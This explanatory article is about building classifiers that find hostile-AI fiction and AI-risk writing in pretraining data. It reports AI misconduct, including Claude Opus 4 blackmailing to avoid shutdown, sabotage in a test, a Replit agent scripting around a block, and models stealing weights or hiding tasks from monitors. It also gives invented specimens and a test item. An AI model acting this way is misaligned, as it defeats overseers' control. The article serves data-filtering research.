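# Building classifiers to find malevolent-AI fiction and AI-risk writing in pretraining data

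## What would the classifier look for, and why?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web and includes both stories about hostile machines and serious writing about the dangers of AI. Some researchers suspect that this text makes a model more likely to behave like the machines it describes. Anyone who wants to test or act on that suspicion has to find the text first, usually with a classifier, a program that gives each document a label, or a score that a threshold turns into a label. Because the only published filter for this material is a simple keyword list, much of the evidence on trained classifiers comes from filters for other subjects.

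### What a pretraining corpus contains

Pretraining consists of a single task, prediction, but a model must learn a lot to do it well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot continue the worked solution of 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication. It also cannot continue a story about two colleagues who are after the same job without some model of what each of them wants. A model that has finished pretraining can therefore imitate a wide range of characters. Developers then turn it into a product through post-training, in which they give it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant and adjust the model until the Assistant's replies are the kind they want.

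The text comes largely from crawls, in which software copies web pages in bulk. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl took two weeks and gathered 2.14 billion pages (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). One person reading a page a minute, day and night, would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Corpus builders clean and combine many such crawls. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web* that recent public corpora contain trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and come with no summary of their contents.

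Sorting by website does not help much, because so many sites are small. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million sites with fewer. They instead sorted the sample by content, into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had a large language model label some of the pages, then trained small classifiers to copy its labels. The categories give a usable overview of a web corpus, but they include mathematics under "Science & Technology" and are too broad to separate out a subject as narrow as hostile AI.

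### The two kinds of target text

Malevolent-AI fiction is invented narrative in which an AI or robot deliberately harms, deceives or dominates people. A made-up specimen:

> The station's computer waited until the last engineer had sealed her helmet, and then it opened the outer door. "You were going to switch me off on Thursday," it told her over the radio.

AI-risk writing is sincere non-fiction about AI systems causing serious harm, from news and essays to technical safety research. Another made-up specimen:

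> We can't reliably check whether a model that behaves well in testing will keep behaving well after release. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to hide that goal from us and to prevent a shutdown.

The passages share almost no vocabulary and were written for different purposes, but each involves an AI that would act against people to keep itself running. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Geodesic Research and elsewhere, describes the AI material in ordinary pretraining text as spanning this range, from fictional depictions to technical papers on scheming systems. Both kinds are part of a larger body of AI discourse, meaning all text about AI systems, which also includes product reviews, programming tutorials and stories about friendly robots. A classifier for the target material has to avoid flagging most of this other text.

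### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on text describing misaligned AIs makes models less aligned. Tice and colleagues credit the idea to Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He set it out in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under his online name, TurnTrout. The argument below combines this hypothesis with Marks and colleagues' account of training.

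1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what many sorts of character will do. Some of these characters are AIs, real or invented.
2. In post-training, it learns to produce the lines of one character, the Assistant. Among the first things it picks up about the Assistant is that the Assistant is an AI.
3. To predict the Assistant, the model draws on what the corpus has taught it about AIs in general. Post-training overrides much of this, but most reliably in the sorts of situation that the training examples cover.
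4. If the corpus mostly depicts AIs that lie, scheme or resist shutdown, an unfamiliar situation will tend to bring out that behaviour.

Fiction could work this way because it supplies characters to imitate. AI-risk writing often has no characters, only claims about what AIs do, but those claims may be enough to have the same effect. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

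Finished models also show traces of the corpus in their behaviour. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it. Their prompt already implied a secret goal, so the experiment is evidence about where the model got a villain's goal, but doesn't show that it had one beforehand.

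Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a less artificial case, quoting Anthropic's report on Claude 4. According to the report, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic safety study. This was probably because transcripts from the study had ended up in the training data. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

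Turner himself told Transformer that the hypothesis is "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that many of the failures researchers now see in models closely match failures people had predicted online. He says the forecasters may have been right, researchers may look only for the failures they expect, or the forecasts may have helped cause the failures. These explanations are hard to separate by observing finished models. Tice and colleagues varied the amount of such text in controlled training runs and found that it does affect behaviour, which is stronger evidence than any collection of suggestive incidents.

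The main published dissent is *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group argues that post-training shapes a model's conduct far more than pretraining does. They say Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and very little like the Terminator, despite everything written about the character on the web. They expect misbehaviour to come increasingly from training that rewards finishing hard tasks. Their example is a coding agent at the software company Replit, which edited a file against instructions, wrote a script to get around the resulting block, and then tried to persuade its users to make the edit.

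They also discount the clearest experiment supporting the hypothesis, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat and found that it cheated more. The researchers used those documents in a separate, concentrated stage of training, and simple post-training removed most of the effect.

This is a good argument about situations that post-training covers. Step 3 is about the situations post-training misses, and the disagreement is largely about how often a deployed model encounters them. The AI Futures Project also concedes that if the worry is justified, the remedy is to clean the training data, which would require finding the text.

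### Anthropic's diagnosis of the blackmail tests

The best-known claim that a real model faced such a situation is about a 2025 test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email system. The emails showed that an executive was about to take the model offline and implied that he was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to expose him, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the rate at up to 96%.

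In May 2026 the company gave its own explanation for its model's blackmail in a post on X, quoted by both The Indian Express and Euronews (2026). It said it believed the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and as keen to preserve itself, and that post-training at the time had made the behavior neither worse nor better.

The evidence is in a longer technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model working through tools such as an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model, lacking guidance, took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. Two results support them:

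- In a related test, where the model had a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A new name presumably loosens the tie to the character that post-training had built up. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude.
- Extra training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. A large set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

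Both results fit the diagnosis, but neither tests it directly, because the researchers added good stories rather than removing the bad ones and retraining. A remedy can also work without reversing the cause. Another of their datasets contained only conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of close imitations of the test, but this doesn't show that a lack of such conversations caused the blackmail.

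The two accounts also differ in scope. According to the post on X, internet text in general is responsible, while Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The difference matters for a classifier because AI-risk writing can stay in the corpus if only fiction is responsible. The published experiments do not settle which account is right.

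Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, and the fixes it describes did not involve searching the corpus for bad text. This somewhat weakens the practical case for a filter. It weakens the case for measurement less, because it is hard to judge a claim about the influence of evil-AI text without knowing how much of it the corpus contains.

### How to state a classifier's accuracy

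Suppose that a corpus has 100 documents, that 10 of them belong to the target class, and that a classifier flags 12.

| | In the target class | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, 10 of them in the target class, and the classifier flags 12 documents, 8 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target class, here 8 of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of target documents that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-target documents that it flags, here 4 of 90, or about 4%. The *flag rate* is the share of all documents that it flags, here 12%, and the *prevalence* is the share of all documents that belong to the target class, here 10%.

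Most classifiers produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score above which a document counts as flagged. Moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The same classifier might flag only 6 documents at a stricter threshold, all correctly, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. At a looser threshold, it might flag 25, including all 10 targets, for a precision of 40%.

### Three uses, with different demands

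**Measuring** a corpus is the use that best tolerates classifier errors. Readers of Wettig and colleagues' map of topics and formats, for example, want the proportions, so errors on single pages hardly matter as long as their overall rate is known. In the table, a third of the flags are wrong, but the true count can still be recovered. Multiplying the 12 flagged documents by the precision gives 8 correct flags, and dividing those by the recall gives a total of 10. This correction requires estimating precision and recall on a hand-checked sample that resembles the corpus.

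**Removing** text leaves much less room for error, because later calculations can't correct mistakes. The classifier in the table would leave 2 target documents in the corpus and discard 4 non-target ones. In the same proportions, a filter on Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would discard about 86 million non-target pages. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic examples, which the classifier in the table would not do. The article gives no experiment for that figure, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

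Some AI-risk writing may be worth removing even if the hypothesis is false. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in the same article that a model that has never read about the security measures around it would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposes it. A classifier for this purpose would need high recall on a narrow set of technical documents and could ignore fiction.

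**Marking or down-weighting** keeps flagged documents in the training data. In conditional pretraining, one of the remedies Turner has proposed, developers label stories of harmful AI so that the model learns to treat them as bad examples. According to Transformer, this can work even if some stories are missed, because a model that has learned the pattern from labelled stories can apply it to similar unlabelled ones. Down-weighting means training on flagged documents less often. A wrong flag then only reduces the model's exposure to a harmless document, so a developer can use a looser threshold than for removal. But if wrong labels fall mostly on one kind of text, such as sober reporting on AI accidents, marking may teach the model that this kind of text is bad too.

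## How should the label be defined?

Developers need to decide which documents a classifier should flag before they can build or test it. That decision depends on how they think the text causes harm. Self-fulfilling misalignment could work in several ways, and a document that matters a lot under one may be irrelevant under another.

### The harm decides the target

If the worry is that a model will copy a character, the label should cover any depiction of what an AI does, such as lying to a ship's crew or locking a door. Most of these depictions are probably in fiction, but a filter limited to fiction would miss some that matter, such as the safety-study transcripts that probably led Claude 4 to play a deceptive AI.

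If the worry is that a model will learn how to misbehave successfully, the label should cover technical writing that explains how. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give two examples of what a developer might remove for this reason: information about honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody is watching) and about chain-of-thought monitoring (checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Tice and colleagues also say that detailed discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring may need filtering, although they generally favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. The author's attitude doesn't matter, because a paper that warns about a trick explains it as well as one that recommends it.

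The worry may instead be that the model learns from the corpus to expect that AIs generally turn on people. In that case, the label should cover sincere predictions as well as stories, because plain statements can be enough to have this effect, as in the Pangolin experiment. Transformer describes the theory in similarly broad terms, as covering almost anything about how AI might misbehave.

Under any of these definitions, a document's topic is a poor guide to its label. Tice and colleagues generated two sets of synthetic documents, millions in total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AI takes the misaligned action in one set and the aligned action in the other, often after considering and rejecting the misaligned one. The two sets share their scenarios and much of their vocabulary, but training on them moved models in opposite directions. A label meant to catch bad examples therefore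 has to depend on what the AI finally does. But a story in which an AI works out how to disable its monitor and then decides against it still contains the method, so a label meant to catch know-how does not have to depend on the outcome.

The same experiment provides little evidence about whether stories or sincere writing matter more. Each set mixed research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters with science fiction and film plot summaries, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of each genre.

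Whatever the definition, annotators can judge only what a document contains, while the developer cares about how it affects a model. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this limit in their filter for medical knowledge, noting that some medical text does little for a model's medical ability and some non-medical text improves it. The mismatch is likely to be larger for misalignment, because it is clear why a pharmacology paper would teach pharmacology, but nobody knows which features of a robot story, if any, affect a model's conduct.

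### Two published targets

Tice and colleagues define their target category very broadly. It includes writing about AI misalignment and any text that depicts intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans. Read literally, this definition also covers stories about alien invasions. To check their filter, they labelled 529 documents, and 230 fell into this category. The rest were neutral writing about AI, rare examples of AIs behaving well, and documents unrelated to AI.

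One document that Tice and colleagues' filter removed shows how broadly the label can be applied. It is part of a podcast transcript, and most of the extract advertises a free course on professional networking. Near the end, the guest remarks that humans would be in endless genocidal conflict with any other equally intelligent species. The extract doesn't mention AI, but they present it as a reference to conflict between humans and AIs.

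The broad definition suits the study's purpose, which was to test whether AI discourse affects alignment at all. The study added its own documents to a corpus with as little AI discourse as possible, and any text about hostile machines left in that corpus would have weakened the comparison. A developer filtering pretraining data for a commercial model has more reason to keep the definition narrow, because each unnecessary category removes useful text.

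Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) suggest a much narrower definition in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They built a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in their closing remarks they propose a similar one for misalignment, which they did not build. The misalignment filter would remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour such as scheming, deception and sabotage, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour. They expect that a model trained without this text might be less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to.

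The proposal fits the first of those hopes better than the second. Removing the papers addresses know-how directly. But if models pick up their inclinations from characters, the proposal leaves nearly all of the characters in the data, because novels about murderous computers are not research papers and seldom encourage the behavior they depict. Annotators would also have the difficult task of judging whether a strategy is *effective*, which is sometimes an open research question. Finally, much of the removed text would be safety research, so the model might be less useful to people who study these failures.

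Neither publication shows which target is better. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on theirs. Tice and colleagues trained models on a corpus after removing general AI discourse as well as text about hostile machines, so their results can't show that the boundary of their category is in the right place.

### Separate attributes in place of one label

It is safer to ask annotators several simpler questions about each document and define targets afterwards as combinations of the answers. A project that only asks for a yes or no on one of these targets will have to start labeling again if that target turns out to be wrong.

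Researchers have already categorized public debate about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 57 interviews with AI professionals with an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It mentions an earlier scheme that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI development should speed up), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The paper instead separates three debates that cut across such narratives: how people build AI, whether an AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and how people ought to use it. The distinction between tool and mind is also useful for a classifier, because an article about biased hiring software may describe serious harm without giving a model a character to copy.

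The table sets out a scheme of this kind and applies it to two documents. One is the previous section's story about a space station computer that opens the outer door. The other is an imaginary technical paper on how a model could word its reasoning to hide a task from a monitor.

| Attribute | Possible values | Space-station story | Monitoring paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | none; AI as a tool; AI that makes choices; other non-human mind | AI that makes choices | AI that makes choices |
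| Hostile conduct | none; narrated; predicted or possible; considered but rejected | narrated | predicted or possible |
| Kind of text | fiction; sincere | fiction | sincere |
| Author's stance | endorses; warns; reports; mocks; none | none | warns |
| Share of the document | 0 to 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Method explained | yes; no | no | yes |

The conduct attribute should record whether the AI deliberately harms, deceives or dominates people, whatever its motive. Many AIs in AI-risk writing have no ill will toward people. The standard paperclip-making AI, for example, destroys humanity because people are in the way, and an annotator looking for hatred would miss it. This definition excludes accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to see a cyclist, so a project covering all AI-risk writing would need another value for them.

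The last attribute is needed to define the know-how target. Two sincere warnings that AI models may hide their goals can match on every other attribute, even if only one explains how models could do so.

With these attributes, each target becomes a rule:

| Target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Copied character | An AI makes choices, and the text narrates hostile conduct; fiction or sincere |
| Know-how | The text explains a method of AI misbehaviour; any kind of text, any stance |
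| Expectation | An AI makes choices, and the text narrates or predicts hostile conduct; any stance except mockery |
| Tice and colleagues | An AI or other non-human mind is in conflict with humans, in fact, fiction or prediction; any stance |
| Chen and colleagues | Either a research paper explains an effective method, or the author endorses the conduct |

The station story meets the copied-character and expectation rules, and it fits the target used by Tice and colleagues but not the one used by Chen and colleagues. The monitoring paper meets every rule except the copied-character one. Each rule also needs a minimum share of the document that must meet it, which neither publication gives.

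Simple questions may also be easier to put into words. Chen and colleagues gave a large model a written description of harmful weapons content and asked it to flag violations. This method scored best on their synthetic test documents. But when they added it as a second step in filtering the real corpus, the model trained on the result did slightly better on questions about weapons, although the filtering was meant to make it do worse. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the test documents, and that labelled examples convey the nuances of "harm" better than a prompt does. Nobody has shown that splitting the question into attributes would solve this, though "does the text narrate an AI deceiving someone?" leaves less to interpretation than "is this text harmful?"

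Labeling each attribute separately takes more work and creates more chances for error. If annotators get each attribute right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will get all the attributes in a three-attribute rule right only about 86% of the time.

### Documents, passages or tokens

The definition should also specify how much text one label covers. With one label for the whole podcast transcript, the only options are to keep the single remark or to discard a lot of harmless conversation along with it.

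Rathi and Radford compared the two extremes, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove medical material while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. One filter dropped whole documents. The other acted on single tokens and had two versions. In the milder version, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaced each medical token.

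For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents did. After the stricter token filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

Labelling tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of another language model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into separate features, gave them about 600 that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover the phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

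In another experiment, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, and gave each token the label of the sentence or document around it. Token classifiers trained on these cheaper, coarser labels made only slightly worse filters, so annotators who label whole documents can still supply training data for a finer-grained filter.

Rathi and Radford hypothesise that their results extend to misalignment stories and to writing about evaluations. This is plausible for writing about evaluations, because an explanation of how to evade a monitor uses distinctive technical terms and usually occupies identifiable sentences. There is more reason for doubt about stories, some of it from their own analysis. They contrast medicine with toxic language, which consists mostly of ordinary words in an objectionable context. Hostile conduct in a story is more like toxic language.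 The sentence "it opened the outer door" is sinister only if the reader knows that "it" is a computer that wants the engineer dead. Their classifier does use the text on both sides of a token, which it needs even to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus, but they did not test it on anything that depends on plot.

Some attributes make sense only for longer stretches of text. An essay may quote a prediction of AI takeover for a paragraph and then spend ten pages rebutting it. An annotator who saw only the quotation would get the author's stance wrong, and a token-level filter that removed the quotation would leave the rebuttal without the claim it answers. A reasonable compromise is to label conduct and method for each passage of a few hundred words, and to label the kind of text and the author's stance once for the whole document.

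Word counts also depend on whether labels apply to whole documents or to passages. If a 50,000-word novel contains one 500-word scene with a murderous robot, labeling the document adds 50,000 words to the total, while labeling only the passage adds 500.

### How far do annotators agree?

Two people who apply the same definition will still disagree about some documents, and the amount of disagreement is a test of the definition. Suppose that annotators A and B each label the same 100 documents:

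| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 documents, which sounds good. But most documents are clearly outside the target, and two people who flagged documents at random would agree on many of those. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

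Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Annotator A flags 20% of documents and annotator B flags 15%, so by chance both would flag 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of them and neither would flag 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Adding these gives a p<sub>e</sub> of 0.71, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these annotators achieved just under half of the possible improvement over chance.

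Low agreement limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Suppose a developer treats A's labels as the truth and builds a program that reproduces B's judgement exactly. The program flags 15 documents, including 10 of the 20 that A flagged, so its measured precision is 67% and its measured recall is 50%. These are poor scores for a program that does as well as a trained person. Another program could score higher by learning A's personal habits, and the developer could not tell from the test whether it had become better at finding the target or only at imitating A.

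Tice and colleagues give no agreement figure for their 529 documents. The share of the target they report their filter catching depends on their own reading of a broad category, and other readers might draw its boundary elsewhere. Rathi and Radford face the same difficulty with machine-made labels. Their best token classifier disagrees with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, but they consider those labels noisy and say that a good classifier should not match them perfectly. The 11% therefore includes errors in the labels as well as errors by the classifier.

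Bad labels do further damage if a developer trains a classifier on them. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also tested whether a strong classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels can outperform the weak one. Token classifiers did, but document classifiers consistently performed worse than the weak classifiers that supplied their labels. Developers who label whole documents should therefore not count on a better model to correct for bad labels later.

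Kappa also depends on how common the target is in the sample. In the set that Tice and colleagues labelled, 43% of the documents are target documents, a far higher share than in a random sample of web pages. If two annotators each recognise 90% of target documents, wrongly flag 5% of the others, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa would be about 0.73 on a sample with that share. With the same error rates, it would be about 0.13 on a sample with 1% target documents, because most of the documents that either annotator flags would be mistakes, and they would rarely make the same mistake. An agreement figure from an enriched sample can therefore make a definition look much more reliable than it would be on the corpus.

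High agreement between labelers doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct. Two copies of one language model, given the same instructions, will label nearly every document the same way, including the ones they both get wrong. People who trained together can also make the same mistakes.

Calculating kappa separately for each attribute shows which ones annotators disagree about. If they agree about agents and conduct but not about whether an author is warning or mocking, a developer can still measure a filter for copied characters accurately, because its rule ignores stance. A filter for expectation has to exclude mockery, so it would need a clearer definition of stance first.

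## Which documents are hard to label?

Attributes other than stance also cause trouble. Most web pages, such as recipes and football reports, are easy to label under any definition because they have nothing to do with AI. A document is hard to label when its vocabulary suggests one label and its meaning suggests another. The table lists ten such documents, with the label each target rule gives them. "Depends" means two careful annotators could follow the rule and still disagree.

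| Document | Copied character | Know-how | Expectation | Tice and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical report of a printer that takes hostages | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| News of a coding agent that evades a restriction | depends | depends | depends | yes | no |
| Lecture on the paperclip maximiser | depends | no | depends | yes | no |
| Study in which a model tries to steal its own weights | yes | depends | yes | yes | depends |
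| Study in which a model never takes the bait | no | depends | no | yes | no |
| Essay denying that AIs will turn on people | no | no | depends | yes | no |
| Plot summary of *2001: A Space Odyssey* | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Script of *Ex Machina* | yes | no | yes | yes | depends |
| Story in which an AI plans a harmful act, then declines | no | depends | no | depends | no |
| Long novel with one hostile scene | depends | no | depends | depends | no |

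### Using a statement and mentioning it

Several of these cases involve the distinction in philosophy of language between using words and mentioning them. People *use* words to talk about the world, as in "bananas have a peel", and *mention* words to talk about the words themselves or about who said them, as in "'bananas' has seven letters". Someone who writes "the claim that chatbots are plotting against us is nonsense" mentions a claim without making it. The sentence shares most of its vocabulary with the claim, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary will tend to label both the same way.

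Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often language models confuse mentioning harmful language with using it. They studied hate speech and misinformation, not writing about AI. They took 1,826 pairs of texts in which one text makes a harmful claim and the other answers it, often repeating a few of its words. In one task, the models had to say whether a text uses or mentions the harmful language. In the other, they had to say whether the text is itself hateful or misinformative.

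| Task | System | Mentions wrongly flagged | Uses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or mention? (misinformation) | GPT-4 | 23% | 4% |
| Use or mention? (misinformation) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 50% |
| Is it misinformation? | GPT-4 | 10% | 8% |
| Is it misinformation? | RoBERTa fake-news classifier | 98% | 5% |
| Is it hate speech? | GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| Is it hate speech? | RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | 18% | 27% |

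GPT-4 mislabeled nearly a quarter of the refutations as the misinformation they refuted. GPT-3.5 Turbo made fewer errors of that kind, but only because it labeled half of the real misinformation as mentions. RoBERTa is a much smaller language model, of a type that developers often adapt into classifiers that take little compute. The version adapted for fake news flagged almost all of the refutations and the misinformation, so its output seems to have depended on the subject of a text and not on what the author said about it.

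GPT-4 was more likely to flag a reply wrongly when it had misjudged whether the reply used or mentioned the harmful language (16% of the time, compared with 5% when it had judged correctly). Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. These results favour asking annotators and models about use and mention in a separate question before asking them for a label.

These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. The pairs are also harder to classify than a random sample of web pages, because every refutation answers a specific harmful claim. The figures are more useful as a warning about small classifiers, which anyone filtering billions of documents will be tempted to use.

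### Warnings, thought experiments and safety research

Most AI-risk writing is use rather than mention, though it can look like mention because the writers disapprove of what they describe. Someone who warns that AI systems will deceive their developers makes that claim in earnest and disapproves only of the deception, whereas someone who refutes a myth about vaccines rejects the claim itself.

A single attribute for the author's stance doesn't distinguish what the author thinks of the conduct from whether the author thinks the claim is true, so annotators should record the two separately. An essay denying that AIs will turn on people fits none of the scheme's existing stances, but with two attributes it could fall outside the expectation rule. Only training runs can show whether a model trained on many such denials would absorb the denial or just the association between AIs and plotting.

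Thought experiments are harder, because the author asserts something but not the story itself. A made-up passage from a lecture on the paperclip maximiser:

> Suppose we ask a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as it can. It would have no reason to confine itself to the factory, and it would have a reason to keep us from switching it off, since it can't make paperclips while it is off.

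The paperclip story illustrates a general claim, that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown. Many people who tell the story believe this claim, though no philosopher expects the story to come true with actual paperclips. An annotator will therefore record a hypothetical if they label the story, but a prediction if they label the general claim. The general claim is the better choice for the expectation rule, because it is what the author sincerely tells the reader.

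The copied-character rule requires narrated conduct, and the lecture doesn't meet it because it uses only "would" and "suppose". Other versions tell the same story in the past tense, with a factory and a doomed engineer, and those do meet the rule. The grammar may affect what a model learns less than it affects the label. Claude Opus 4 picked up the character, whichever form it came from, and gave making paperclips as its secret goal.

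Safety research has the most misleading vocabulary. Tice and colleagues generated test questions from passages of real safety writing. In one passage, researchers report that a model acted against its developer, including by trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In another, researchers gave a model a series of honeypots and found that it "never took the opportunity to defect". Both passages use the terms of the scheming literature, but only the first describes a model behaving badly, so they get opposite labels under the copied-character rule.

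Neither label shows whether the paper contains know-how. The study with the well-behaved model may explain how its honeypots worked, and a model could use that explanation to recognise a honeypot. If the rule is to flag know-how, that study may therefore be the more important of the two to flag.

Papers of this kind also mix fiction and fact. In the blackmail test, the setting was fictional, but a real model wrote the threats. A transcript posted without its introduction would read like a short story. Since the conduct is real, the transcript is better labelled as sincere, with a note that the setting is fictional.

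The test questions are also hard to label. One of them tells an AI to design its successor and offers a choice between making the successor loyal to its developers and making it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears compliant. A web page listing thousands of these questions would describe thousands of misaligned acts without narrating, predicting or endorsing any of them, and it would pair each act with a well-behaved alternative. The scheme needs another value for conduct that a text presents only as an option.

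### News of real incidents

News reports about AI incidents can be hard to label. When the Replit coding agent got around a block and then lobbied its users, it was the kind of event that reporters describe with verbs that suggest intent, such as "refused", "lied" or "went rogue". Reporters use some of the same verbs for accidents, as when a headline says that a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

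In the Replit case, the agent seems to have pursued an end against its instructions. But getting around a technical block doesn't clearly harm, deceive or dominate anyone, so it may not count as hostile conduct. The agent deceived its users if it told them something false, but merely disobeyed if it gave its honest reasons. A short news item may leave out what the agent told them, while a fuller account would include it.

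Adding evasion of human control to the list of hostile conduct would be sensible, because a label meant to find misaligned AIs would otherwise miss some of the clearest real examples. The report would then meet both the copied-character and the expectation rules. It meets the know-how rule only if the reporter explains how the script worked.

News reports about AI safety tests are also hard to label. In a report headed "AI threatens to expose engineer's affair", the fact that the engineer is fictional may not appear until the fifth paragraph. A classifier given only the opening would label the test as a real incident. This error hardly matters for a copied-character filter, which covers both tests and real incidents, but it would badly distort a count of real incidents.

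### Satire

A made-up specimen:

> READING – Staff at an insurance firm began their third day as hostages on Thursday after the office printer, recently upgraded with artificial intelligence, locked the doors and demanded cyan.

A spoof news story can have a dateline, a plausible employer and a machine that holds people captive. Readers can tell it is a joke because they know from experience that printers run out of cyan at bad moments and that people upgrade devices that don't need it, but little of this is in the text.

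Knowing that a document is satire isn't enough to determine its stance, which also depends on what the author is mocking. The printer story makes fun of pointless upgrades and perhaps of fears about AI, so the expectation rule excludes it. The rule would include a piece in which a spokesman describes his chatbot's fourth lie to a regulator as "a really encouraging sign of engagement", because its author is mocking the company's complacency and means the lying as a serious warning.

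Small models are poor at this kind of judgement. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested models on 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from its Australian counterpart, The Betoota Advocate. The models had to name the real event, person or habit behind each article and explain the joke. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

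Four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 on naming the target. About half of their answers got the lowest score, often because the model restated the article's invented people and events as fact. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on 100 of the Australian articles, averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. The problem therefore depends largely on model size and quality, and a developer who can afford a frontier model for doubtful cases can avoid much of it.

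Gupta and colleagues also found that small models explained the satire better when the prompt split the task into steps: what the narrator presents, what the author really means, and how the difference creates the joke. The literary terms mattered little, because a plain prompt with the same steps usually did even better. This gives some support to labelling by attributes, although the judge may also have given higher scores to the longer, tidier answers that such prompts produce.

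That study tested whether models can explain satire, not whether they can detect it. *WISE* (2025), a study of satirical and fake news on the web, cites an early detection system by Rubin and colleagues that relied on hand-built linguistic cues and reached an F-score of about 0.87 (the F-score combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). *WISE* also describes the use of newer neural models for satire as an open problem.

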